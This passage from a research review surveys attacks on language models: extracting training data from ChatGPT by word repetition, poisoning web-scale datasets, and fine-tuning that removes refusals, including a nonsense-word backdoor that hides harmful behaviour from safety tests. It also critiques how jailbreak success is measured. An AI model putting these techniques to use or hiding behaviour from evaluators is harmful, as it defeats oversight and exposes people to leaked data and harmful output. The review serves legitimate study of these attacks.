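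$$\mathrm{Gen}(p) = x$$

and the difference lies in $p$. A passage is discoverable if the model produces it when $p$ is the text that came just before it in the training data. It is extractable if an attacker who has never seen the training data can find any $p$ that works.

Earlier studies had prompted models with pieces of their own training data and found that many had memorised about 1% of it, but attackers had extracted far less. The group that attacked GPT-2 had confirmed only about 600 passages, because it had to search the web by hand for each one. Nasr and colleagues suspected that such attacks were already working well but that the checking was too slow to show it.

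They therefore automated the checking. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's training data secret, so the team combined four public datasets, nine terabytes in all, and indexed them so that a computer could look up any phrase quickly. They counted an output as memorised if it contained at least 50 tokens in a row that appeared word for word in this collection. To choose that length, they compared recent news articles with a large, older dataset. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

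A match under this rule is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but the method misses anything not in the collection. When the team searched Google by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs, it found 150 on the web, while the collection contained only 70.

At first ChatGPT seemed to have memorised almost nothing. When the team used the kind of prompt that had worked on other models, only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens they collected from GPT-3.5 belonged to copied passages. The figure was 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a sibling model that follows instructions but doesn't hold conversations.

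Then Milad Nasr found that when he asked ChatGPT to repeat certain words without stopping, it broke off after a few hundred repetitions and produced unrelated text. Most of this was nonsense, but some was training data, which ChatGPT now gave out about 150 times as often as in normal use. Other people had noticed the behaviour by early August but, like the team at first, did not realise where the text came from. Only the comparison with a reference collection could show where it came from.

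Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 different passages for $200 in fees. The longest, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters long. Others included poems, computer code and the contact details of dozens of people. Of 15,000 sampled outputs, 16.9% contained personal information that the team could match to its collection.

The researchers thought that an attacker with more money could extract far more text, perhaps a gigabyte. That figure is a rough guess because it assumes that ChatGPT would keep yielding new text as the open model GPT-Neo did, but they did count the 10,000 passages. The method could confirm only text that was already on the web, so it can't show that ChatGPT would reveal anything secret. An attacker also could not choose whose details came out, and the trick failed on every other commercial model the team tried.

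In the follow-up test most useful to companies, Nasr and colleagues checked whether ChatGPT would complete text they already knew it had memorised. They removed the last 50 tokens from each of the 1,000 longest passages it had leaked and asked it to finish them, which is the standard test for discoverable memorisation. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of the passages exactly, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct completed 75%.

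A company that ran this test only on the finished chatbot would have concluded that it had memorised very little, because training the model for conversation had hidden the text without removing it. Nasr and colleagues argued that testers need the model as it was before that training, which OpenAI had not released, so outsiders could not have tested it properly. The 75% is strong evidence that both models had memorised the same text before their later training diverged. It doesn't mean that the sibling model had memorised three-quarters of its training data, because the test used only passages that had already leaked.

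It is less certain why repetition had this effect. During training, a special marker separates one document from the next, and a model learns to ignore whatever comes before the marker. Nasr and colleagues suspect that a long run of one token has a similar effect, so the model stops treating the text as a conversation. They found signs of this inside LLaMA, Meta's open model, but LLaMA did not leak training data when it stopped repeating the token, and they could not examine ChatGPT's internals.

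### Training data that strangers could change

Some weaknesses arise before a model exists. Hundreds of papers had studied how poisoned training data affects a model, but most assumed that an attacker could get the data into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (February 2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues asked whether that assumption was realistic.

Many large collections of captioned images are only lists of web addresses and captions, since storing the pictures would be expensive and might raise copyright or privacy problems. Everyone who uses such a list has to download the pictures again. Some website owners stop paying for their domain names, and whoever buys a lapsed name controls what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two popular lists, LAION-400M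 and COYO-700M. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures.

To see whether anyone still downloaded the images, the researchers bought some expired domain names from each of ten image lists and recorded the requests that arrived. They sent back only an error message, so no one received a poisoned image. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have tampered with.

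To test whether changing a tiny share of a dataset could do damage, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on the result. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time. In a similar test, the attack made a safety filter wrongly flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

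For text, Carlini and colleagues studied Wikipedia, which appears in the training data of many language models. Volunteers usually undo vandalism there within minutes, but Wikipedia regularly publishes complete copies of itself, and model developers train on those copies. A bad edit that is live when the copying reaches its article stays in that copy permanently. The researchers could predict that moment to within about half an hour for most articles. They combined this with 18 months of records on how quickly editors reversed changes, and estimated that an attacker could get false material into 6.5% of English articles. They estimated higher rates for 22 of the 35 other languages they analysed, up to 25.3%.

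Carlini and colleagues calculated those percentages without editing Wikipedia, and they accept that its limits on rapid editing and bans on abusive users would probably keep a real attacker well below those figures. They also did not train a language model on tampered Wikipedia text. Their paper is therefore good evidence that an outsider could get material into the training data, but it provides little evidence of how that material would affect a chatbot.

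They looked for signs that someone had already used lapsed domain names in this way. In the two lists they checked, they found one domain that had changed hands and now returned different pictures. It belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

To defend against the domain trick, the maker of a list can publish a digital fingerprint of each image, so that the downloader can discard anything that doesn't match. Six of the ten lists adopted this. But the check also discards harmless images that websites have resized or re-encoded. Of 3.3 million images in one list from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still had the same fingerprint. For Wikipedia, the team suggested copying the articles in random order or holding each copy back until editors had reviewed it. Neither remedy works for general collections of web pages such as Common Crawl, where no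 one holds a trusted original and no editor checks the changes.

### Further training by a customer

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a customer's examples, usually to suit it to a particular job. OpenAI began selling fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, and Meta had already released Llama 2 for anyone to download and adapt. That October, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how fine-tuning affected both models' refusals.

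They wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibited. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of replies that scored 5. They then fine-tuned the models on several kinds of data and repeated the test.

| Data for fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
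| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience with no harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, a public set of ordinary tasks | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another such set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.)

The harmful examples came from red-teaming data Anthropic published in 2022, and training a model on ten of them cost less than 20 cents. As far as Qi and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's screening of customers' data flagged none of them. A stricter filter could have caught them, since GPT-4 classified all 100 as harmful. But the ten examples of obedience contained nothing objectionable and passed every filter the team tried. They taught the model a new character that always did as it was told.

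The Alpaca and Dolly results involve no attacker. In the paper's example, a company that fine-tuned a model for tutoring schoolchildren might weaken its refusals without knowing it. The increases were much smaller than those from harmful data, but they appeared in every case the team tried. Qi and colleagues offered two possible reasons. The model may forget part of its safety training as it learns new material, or training that rewards helpful answers may conflict with training that rewards refusals. Their experiments did not distinguish between them. With Llama 2, they also found that faster, rougher training did more damage, so some of the loss depends on how carefully the customer works.

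Mixing examples of refusals into the customer's data only partly helped. With 100 of them, the rate for the model trained on 100 harmful examples fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original model's 1.8%.

Testing the model after fine-tuning is another safeguard, but the team showed how a customer could get past it. They trained GPT-3.5 to refuse harmful requests unless a request ended with a few nonsense words. On the normal test it scored 4.2%, close to the original model, but with the nonsense words added it scored 63.3%. Researchers on data poisoning had long described this kind of backdoor, and a customer could now install one through a commercial service. Both here and in the case Nasr and colleagues found in ChatGPT, the finished model passed a reasonable test because the test did not include the input that triggered the flaw.

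The rates have the same weaknesses as those in that year's jailbreak studies, since they mix political campaigning with malware and don't measure whether the harmful answers would have worked. But fine-tuning on only ten examples raised the rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, an increase far too large for scoring errors to explain. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

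### Which part was at fault?

Companies could fix some of these flaws in the software around the model, without changing the model itself. Samoilenko's attack on ChatGPT needed a web page that loaded images from any address, and Rehberger's needed software that let text from one plugin trigger another. In February 2023 Willison quoted a report by Ludwig Stumpp, who had read the secret key of a well-known GPT-3 application. Stumpp blamed software that ran part of the model's reply as code. Fixing such software stops the theft even if the model still follows an attacker's instructions.

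The tendency to follow planted instructions comes from the model. Greshake and colleagues' attacks on the mock assistant became dangerous because the software had given it email, an address book and a memory, without which it could not have spread anything. But limiting tools would not have prevented Bing Chat's false summaries, because summarising pages was its job.

Memorised text is also a property of the model, although the personal details were there only because someone had collected them for training. Filters in the software can hide such text, but they can also create new leaks. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 preprint co-written by Carlini, describes attacks that exploit the components around a model. In one attack, the researchers reconstructed private keys from the training data by exploiting a filter that stops the model from repeating that data, even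 though the model had not memorised the keys.

Lapsed domain names and badly timed copies of Wikipedia are problems in the data supply that no change to a chatbot's design would fix. The weakness in fine-tuning involves both the data and the model, because the customer supplies the examples and the model loses its refusals so easily. OpenAI could at least screen the customer's examples, add refusals to them and test the resulting model, since the training took place on its own computers. Meta had no such control over Llama 2 once people had downloaded it.

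## How did this work become a research field?

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at annual peer-reviewed conferences, the best known of which are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. In 2022 these three accepted 48 papers on AI safety, according to one count in which a language model read the title and abstract of every accepted paper. The number rose to 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. In 2026 ICML and ICLR alone accepted 999, before NeurIPS had met. The conferences were also growing, but safety papers rose from 1.0% of all accepted papers in 2022 to 6.1% in 2025.

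### What the counts include

The yearly figures mostly describe the growth of AI safety as a whole, which covers far more than attacks on chatbots. The largest topic in this count is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers accepted between 2019 and 2026. Adversarial robustness (how well models withstand deliberate attack) has 298 papers and red teaming has 286, which together make up a quarter of the total.

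Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety*, sorted conference papers in much the same way and got larger numbers.

| Year | Safety papers at three conferences | Share of accepted papers | Safety papers in Silva's count | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The counts differ mainly because Silva covered ten conferences rather than three. The other seven are three conferences on language processing, three on the ethics of technology, and AAAI, which takes papers from all of AI. In 2025 the ten conferences accepted 20,160 papers, compared with about 12,000 at the three. The difference nearly disappears when each count is divided by the number of papers accepted.

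That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both counts used models from the same Chinese developer, DeepSeek. The models read only titles and abstracts, and sorted papers into almost the same four classes. If a kind of paper was misclassified in one count, it was probably misclassified in the other.

Silva also ran a second pass to remove papers in which safety was a side issue, which cut the candidates from 3,172 to 2,182. This was the least reliable step. When Silva repeated it with another company's model, the two models' results matched 85% of the time, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance because most of the papers passed.

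Silva labels 422 papers as red teaming and 127 as adversarial robustness, while the other count divides attack research almost evenly between the two topics. Together, the topics make up about 25% of safety papers in both counts. In the other count, adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, but in Silva's, more than half of the 2020 safety papers were about understanding models. Each count includes only a few dozen safety papers from 2020, so a handful of borderline cases could change which topic was largest that year.

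Many cases are borderline under Silva's rules. They classify an attack that extracts training text from a language model as safety, but a method for training a model without exposing private data as ethics. They usually classify an attack on an image classifier as reliability, so the safety category leaves out most of the research on adversarial examples that preceded chatbots.

Broadening the definition of safety changes the result far more than changing the choice of conferences. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, who published their own classification in 2026, counted robustness, the measurement of uncertainty and all work on explaining models as safety. Silva's first pass classified only 27% of the papers they had called safety the same way. The absolute numbers are therefore hard to interpret without the definition, but both yearly counts rise steeply between 2023 and 2024.

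Neither count shows how much of that rise the discoveries of 2022 and 2023 caused, because ChatGPT had also made language models a far more popular subject for every kind of research. The conference count that began in 2019 shows that many of the new safety papers came from people outside the established safety groups. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organisation or funder dedicated to AI safety, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026, though the method probably missed some links.

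### Evidence without peer review

The conference counts leave out most of the early evidence because it had not appeared at a conference. Kleinberg and colleagues reviewed the literature in August 2023 and recorded which papers had passed peer review.

| Subject of the papers | Peer-reviewed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats, such as fraud and malware | 27 | 36 | 75% |
| Ways of preventing misuse | 20 | 42 | 48% |
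| Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and prompt injection | 3 | 15 | 20% |

The sample is small, and Kleinberg and colleagues chose the papers from their own knowledge rather than through a systematic search. They attributed the many unreviewed papers to the field being new. Some of the papers on threats dated back to 2004, so there had been far more time to review them. The low figure for vulnerabilities therefore mostly reflects how recent the work was, and is not evidence that reviewers had rejected it.

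Several of the main papers of 2023 did pass review later.

| Paper | First posted | Where it appeared after review | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greshake and colleagues, on indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | AISec 2023 | Computer security |
| Wolf and colleagues, on the limits of safety training | April 2023 | ICML 2024 | Machine learning |
| Wei and colleagues, on why jailbreaks work | July 2023 | NeurIPS 2023 | Machine learning |
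| Qi and colleagues, on fine-tuning | October 2023 | ICLR 2024 | Machine learning |
| Schulhoff and colleagues, on HackAPrompt | November 2023 | EMNLP 2023 | Language processing |

Wolf and colleagues' paper took more than a year to be published. In less time than that, OpenAI changed GPT-3.5 so that most of the jailbreaks people were sharing stopped working. Anyone who waited for peer review before reporting a flaw in a particular product risked describing one that had already been fixed. Preprints avoided the delay, and people who broke chatbots for fun had no reason to write for a conference. Goodside posted on Twitter and Willison on his blog because their readers were there.

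Machine-learning researchers were also used to working from preprints. Carlini kept a list of preprints on adversarial examples, which had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025. Waseda University's *New pages* announces a continuation that uses a program trained on Carlini's list to pick out new preprints every week. Papers on chatbot attacks joined a literature in which people already read, cited and argued over work before it had passed peer review.

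Publishing this way let outsiders check a claim immediately. When Goodside proposed a defence in September 2022, a programmer broke it without being asked to review it. Attacking a defence is the test that matters in this subject, but conference reviewers seldom have time to do it. Publishing this way also opened the subject to people without a university post, some of whom found flaws that the laboratories had missed.

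Without peer review, nobody had to correct mistakes before others relied on them. The preprints by Liu and colleagues, Zou and colleagues, and Branch and colleagues all contained inconsistent figures that a careful reviewer might have caught. Reviewers also ask how often an attack failed, which a screenshot on Reddit doesn't show.

Such weaknesses could then pass into surveys. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, a 2023 survey of ChatGPT's security by Gupta and colleagues relied mainly on news articles and blog posts. Such a survey covers a wide range of reported attacks, but it can be hard for readers to tell an attack that succeeded once from a tested method.

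Publishing informally did not guarantee an audience either, as the neglect of Preamble's preprint on prompt injection had shown.

### One method under 29 names

In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) at the security company Palo Alto Networks examined what the growing literature on attacks covered. They took 932 papers from a database kept by Promptfoo, which sells software for testing language models, and had Google's Gemini list every attack that each paper described or cited. They excluded tampering with training data because they wanted only attacks on a finished model in use, which left 863 papers.

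Of these, 712 (83%) referred to at least one jailbreaking technique, 192 to prompt injection and 55 to the disclosure of private information. (One paper could refer to all three.) The 83% overstates the interest in jailbreaks as Willison defined them, because Iyer and colleagues count direct attacks on a developer's instructions as jailbreaking and reserve "prompt injection" for instructions that arrive through outside sources such as web pages and files. Their main reference for these direct attacks is HackAPrompt, whose winning phrase broke no safety rule.

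They also sorted the attacks by what the attacker wanted, which avoids part of this problem. In the second half of 2023, 92% of the distinct attacks aimed to get past a model's safety training. By the first half of 2026 that share had fallen to 74%, while the share that aimed to take over a system or its tools had risen from 5% to 16%. Researchers were slowly moving towards the kind of harm that Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated in February 2023, but most attacks still aimed to get forbidden text out of a model.

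The literature was just as concentrated on particular methods. Some 376 papers referred to Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the automated search that Zou and colleagues published in July 2023. Another 2023 method, AutoDAN, whose name recalls the DAN role-play, appeared in 259. Many of the papers that refer to GCG probably only mention it in passing, so the count reflects how well known it was, not how many people used it. Iyer and colleagues' references still list Zou and colleagues' paper without a journal or conference, three years after it appeared as a preprint.

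GCG was practical for other researchers to use because Zou and colleagues had released their software and the AdvBench requests. A newcomer with a different attack could run both attacks on the same requests and compare the results. Researchers who reuse such sets have said they do so for this reason. Reuse makes comparisons fair, but it also keeps people working on the problem that the first team happened to choose.

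The GCG method appeared under 29 names, and AutoDAN under 11. Some of the variants are probably trivial, such as an abbreviation in one paper and the full name in another, so this doesn't mean that 29 teams each believed they had invented something. But the duplicate names make the field look larger than it is. Iyer and colleagues reduced 6,366 mentions of attacks to 2,521 distinct ones, and had to list more than 50 groups of equivalent names by hand to do it. Someone who reads only titles can't tell whether two papers study the same technique.

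Imprecise wording can also change what a finding means. Shen and colleagues' 131 "communities" were clusters of similar prompts. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) describes them as 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord, which most readers would take to mean groups of people. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda that Gekker, Steratore and colleagues based on interviews with leaders in industry, government and civil society, lists shared terminology as one of the needs.

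Iyer and colleagues' figures depend on Promptfoo's choice of papers, and Promptfoo doesn't publish its criteria. Only three of the 863 papers in its database date from the first half of 2023. Four papers by Greshake, Liu, Wolf, Carlini and their colleagues on attacks or the theory behind them had been posted by then, so the database misses early work. Iyer's team checked for 26 attack papers cited in an independent survey and found only eight in the database. The techniques in the other 18 still appeared, because papers in the database cited them.

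The team argues that if its data are biased, neglected topics are even more neglected than its results suggest. That holds if the database has too many papers on popular subjects, but nobody has tested whether it does. The percentages are best read as a fair description of what one security company thought worth listing. The number of papers rose from 45 in 2023 to 365 in 2025, about as fast as the number of safety papers at the three conferences.

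### Who came together

People from at least four backgrounds worked on these flaws. Machine-learning researchers looked for general causes or methods. Wei and colleagues, for example, traced jailbreaks to two features of training. Computer-security researchers asked what an attacker could reach and what they would gain. Specialists in language processing had long experience of classifying text as acceptable or offensive. Hobbyists mostly attacked models out of curiosity and for fun, as did the 28 people interviewed in the winter of 2022–2023.

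In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who had made or reused collections of attack prompts. To find them, the team searched public repositories and identified 107 suitable datasets and projects. Universities produced 39 of these on their own and 34 with companies. Companies produced 19 on their own, and open-source communities produced 15. Three years after the Reddit jailbreaks, amateurs still contributed, but universities had helped produce about two-thirds of the datasets and projects.

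The interviewees were younger and more academic than the field as a whole. Most were doctoral students, and one was in high school. The team invited 16 people from industry, and three accepted. The interviews therefore provide much more evidence about why graduate students take up the subject than about why companies do.

Most of the researchers had entered the field after ChatGPT appeared, and they described its release as when people began to worry. Some started because ordinary users were publicly jailbreaking chatbots. One became interested after seeing Reddit users share conversations in which ChatGPT gave detailed answers about robbery. Another read an online forum where anonymous users discussed how to "tame" a chatbot with a human persona, and collected their posts as data.

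Others entered the field because the problem suited skills they already had, such as reinforcement learning. One of them disliked the usual work of rewriting prompts, which he felt "does not contribute much in terms of technology". Some people joined through competitions, and one participant wanted to test whether models met the requirements of the European Union's AI Act. Several cared most about repairing a model after an attack, and one of them complained that many attack methods exposed only narrow faults and could not be scaled up.

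Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that 20 of their 22 participants saw the task as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, in which a good method finds many different successes quickly. The other two saw it as recognising bad output, such as hate speech or self-contradiction, and compared a model's replies with labels that people had agreed beforehand. The team attributes the first view to training in reinforcement learning and the second to training in language processing. The list of participants only partly supports this, because 14 of the 22 described themselves as experts in language models or language processing, but only two took the second view. The search view seems to have spread well beyond people trained in reinforcement learning.

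All 22 researchers had a background in computer science, and none had worked on red teaming with an expert from another field. One pointed out that only a professional could judge whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate. Nineteen studied single messages rather than whole conversations, although the amateurs interviewed three years earlier had already described starting with a small request and gradually asking for more.

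Silva's figures show a similar pattern across safety research in general. About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements, 1.1% studied people and 0.8% drew on systems in public use. The coding used only titles and abstracts, so some papers may have used methods that these didn't mention. Even so, the figures differ greatly from 2022 and 2023, when much of the early evidence came from products such as Bing Chat and remoteli.io's Twitter bot. As the subject moved into universities, researchers gained control over their tests but lost much of their contact with the tests that the public ran.

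Silva did the count to see whether safety research addresses harm to Black people. None of the 2,182 safety abstracts names Black communities. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because the definitions put most work on social bias in the ethics class. But race was never a substantial subject even in the 91 papers on testing models for harmful or untrustworthy output, a topic defined to include unfair treatment.

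Researchers from other disciplines have begun to take an interest. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) draws on studies of how young people learn criminal hacking from friends in gaming communities and from free material online. It suggests that attacks on AI systems extend this way of learning to a technique written in ordinary language. This is a starting hypothesis, and it fits poorly with the harmless motives most hobbyists have reported. *Blind Compliance* (2026) compares role-play jailbreaks with coercive control, the pattern of domination found in some abusive relationships.

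*Blind Compliance* also shows how much the line between hobbyist and researcher had blurred. It names the creator of one jailbreak because he publicly takes credit for it and calls his work research. It argues that publishing is justified because jailbreaks are already easy to find, as Zou and colleagues and the HackAPrompt organisers had argued in 2023.

Security companies had been involved from the start, when Preamble reported prompt injection in 2022, and by 2026 they were helping to set the field's priorities. The research agenda by Gekker and colleagues has twelve authors, three of whom work for Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for laboratories and governments. The paper discloses that several of its recommendations match Irregular's services and could enlarge its market. It also describes the independent review ordered by RAND, the research institute behind the project, to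 guard against this conflict of interest.

The agenda's ten most important priorities include deterring foreign governments from stealing AI models, sharing reports of incidents and limiting what AI agents may do. None of them is about stopping users from jailbreaking a chatbot, a subject that 712 of Iyer and colleagues' 863 papers touch on. Some difference was inevitable because the agenda also covers the security of AI companies, but the difference is large enough to suggest that researchers kept studying jailbreaks partly because jailbreaks were easy to study. Researchers could attack public models with ready-made requests and report a success rate.

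## How well has the evidence of 2022 and 2023 held up?

The evidence of 2022 and 2023 gives much stronger support to the claim that attackers could defeat a chatbot's safeguards than to the claim that they could do so as often as the published success rates suggest. A single verified example is enough to show that an attack can work, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this use of red teaming an "existence proof". A success rate needs much more support, because readers apply it to requests, models and attackers that the researchers never tested.

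Most of the examples have held up, especially those in which nobody had to judge whether the attack had worked. Anyone could see whether GPT-3 had printed Goodside's joke phrase. Software checked HackAPrompt entries for an exact phrase, and Nasr and colleagues matched ChatGPT's output to published text word for word.

Jailbreaks are harder to verify because someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful, and some reported successes produced less useful answers than they seemed to. In 2023 Yong and colleagues reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time, and showed the opening of what seemed to be instructions for a bomb. When Souly, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce this in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), they found that GPT-4's replies were mostly vague or incoherent. Although GPT-4 had not refused, its complete replies about explosives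 contained nothing a reader could act on.

### How many tries make one success

An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of requests, on which researchers judge that an attack worked. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that jailbreak studies usually count requests. If a study allows several tries at each request and counts the request as a success if any try works, the rate rises even though the attack and the model stay the same.

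Suppose that each try succeeds 20% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that ten tries all fail is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11%, so at least one of them succeeds 89% of the time. In general, if a single try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Two papers could correctly report success rates of 20% and 89% for the same attack on the same model if one tried each request once and the other counted a success in any of ten tries. Readers cannot reliably convert one figure into the other, because the conversion assumes that every request has the same 20% chance of success on each try. If the model always answers one request in five and never answers the rest, ten tries still produce only 20%.

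Unequal numbers of attempts have distorted at least one published comparison. In October 2023, Huang, Gupta and colleagues reported that varying the settings that control a model's randomness succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 chat model, compared with 31% for the automated suffix search of Zou and colleagues. But they had generated 392 replies to each request, eight at each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising. The suffix search got one reply per request. With 392 tries, a request with a 1% chance of success on each try would succeed at least once 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

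They then repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, generating 49 replies to each of 100 requests at every setting. A single try succeeded about 20% of the time at all but the most random settings, while the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with randomness. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave others a small chance where they had practically none before, and 49 tries can turn a small chance into a large one. Most of the reported advantage therefore came from trying repeatedly.

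Persistence may also explain part of the success of more elaborate jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly forbidden requests to the smallest Llama 2 chat model, 50 times each, without any jailbreak and at a setting that made its answers highly random. For 83% of the requests, the model gave at least one answer that was judged harmful. In an earlier comparison using the same requests and model, the best of 17 jailbreaks had a success rate of 88%, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their figures are only roughly comparable. Users of a chatbot's website also can't usually choose such a random setting.

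Counting an attack as successful if any of many tries works is reasonable when the question is what a determined attacker could get, and Wei and colleagues did so openly. But the resulting rate isn't comparable to one based on single tries. Readers often can't tell which kind of rate a paper reports because, according to Chouldechova and colleagues, papers frequently define the rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release.

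### Requests that were few or poorly chosen

A rate measured on a small set of requests is imprecise. With 32 requests, a measured rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Souly and colleagues calculated that 313 requests are enough to estimate an attack's average score to within about five points, with 90% confidence, even in the worst case.

A larger set doesn't help if the requests are not really forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues reused 160 requests from another study, each intended to break a major AI company's rules. Models answered between 31% and 52% of them without a jailbreak. One request asked how makers of adult content manage their online presence, which no reasonable reading of the rules prohibits. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one of ten requests about politics clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were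 harmless. Political requests inflated the averages reported by Shen and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues in the same way.

Some requests were also impossible to answer. Souly and colleagues found a question in Shen and colleagues' set that asked whether the user had cancer "based on these symptoms" but listed none. About 5% of the instructions in AdvBench, the set that Zou and colleagues released, asked how to make a bomb. A model that had learned to refuse that topic would seem slightly safer overall than it was.

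### Judges that mistook nonsense for success

Researchers who test thousands of replies usually need software to score them. Zou and colleagues used a list of refusal phrases and counted a reply as a success if it contained none of them. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven well-known jailbreak studies and found no common standard for success. Some counted any reply that wasn't a refusal, others asked whether the reply was harmful, and others checked it against Meta's or OpenAI's written policy.

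Souly and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters. They tested 17 jailbreaks with 60 forbidden requests on four models. Few of the jailbreaks worked on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Llama 2, so they included Dolphin, a model whose makers had trained away its safety behaviour, to get enough harmful answers. Five paid reviewers rated each reply, and the team took the median rating. It then compared nine automatic judges with these human scores on 1,361 replies, using a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken).

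| Automatic judge | Average error compared with people | Agreement with people on which jailbreaks worked best (1 is perfect, −1 is reversed) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4, with the instructions from Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning study | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, scored by a language model | +0.01 | 0.85 |

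Searching for refusal phrases overrated the jailbreaks by almost half the scale and tended to rank them in the wrong order. Subtracting these errors wouldn't correct the rates reported in 2023, because the errors depend on the mix of jailbreaks and models in this test. GPT-4's error as a judge is far too small to explain the rise that Qi and colleagues found.

The StrongREJECT judge gives a refusal no points and scores any other reply by how specific and convincing it is. The benchmark has 313 requests in six categories that all the major companies prohibit. Each has a checkable answer that someone with internet access could write within an hour, so publishing the replies gives criminals little help. Souly and colleagues designed both the test and the judge that did best in it, which is a reason for caution. However, a classifier that another team built at the same time agreed with the reviewers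 nearly as well. Huang, Zhang and colleagues later argued that the padding some jailbreaks add to a reply can still mislead the judge.

Souly and colleagues also found a reason why a model can fail to refuse a request and still not help much with it. They gave Dolphin the same requests under 37 jailbreaks. Dolphin refuses nothing, so any drop in the quality of its answers came from the jailbreak. They also wrapped ordinary exam questions in the same jailbreaks and gave them to GPT-4o, which had no reason to refuse. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best overcame other models' refusals tended to produce worse answers. This qualifies the results of 2023, because a criminal who needs working code gains little from a jailbreak that makes the model worse at coding.

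On GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and a Llama 3.1 model, most of the 37 jailbreaks scored well below the rates reported in the papers that introduced them. Some of the difference may be because newer models are better defended, since the suffix attacks still worked on GPT-3.5 but not on the other two. But the best result for each request across all the jailbreaks averaged 0.95 or higher on all three models, so an attacker who tried them all could still get a useful answer to almost any request in the set.

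A judge's mistakes can also make two equally safe models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues show this with a simple formula. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the average reported rate is

$$\text{TPR}\times\alpha+\text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, the true rate is 50% for two models and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. The 60% would arise, for instance, if the judge recognised 90% of the second model's harmful answers but also flagged 30% of its safe ones. This has happened with real models. Claude 2.1 had a particular way of answering safely that two kinds of judge often scored as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

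### A common test

By early 2024 researchers could not say which attack was strongest, because papers tested attacks differently. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) examined ten papers on automated or collected attacks, including those led by Perez, Zou and Shen, and found nine ways of testing them. Changing only the permitted length of a reply shifted success rates by up to 30% when success was judged by the absence of refusal phrases, enough to make comparisons between papers meaningless.

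HarmBench fixes the length of model replies at 512 tokens and tests every attack on the same 510 harmful tasks. Of these, 100 come with specific background text and 110 include an image. The added material makes those tasks nearly impossible to complete with a search engine, so a harmful answer from the model would matter more. Researchers may use 100 of the tasks to adjust their attacks and defences but must keep the other 410 for the final test. Mazeika and colleagues also checked their judge against difficult cases that many earlier judges had misjudged, such as a reply that begins with a refusal and then complies.

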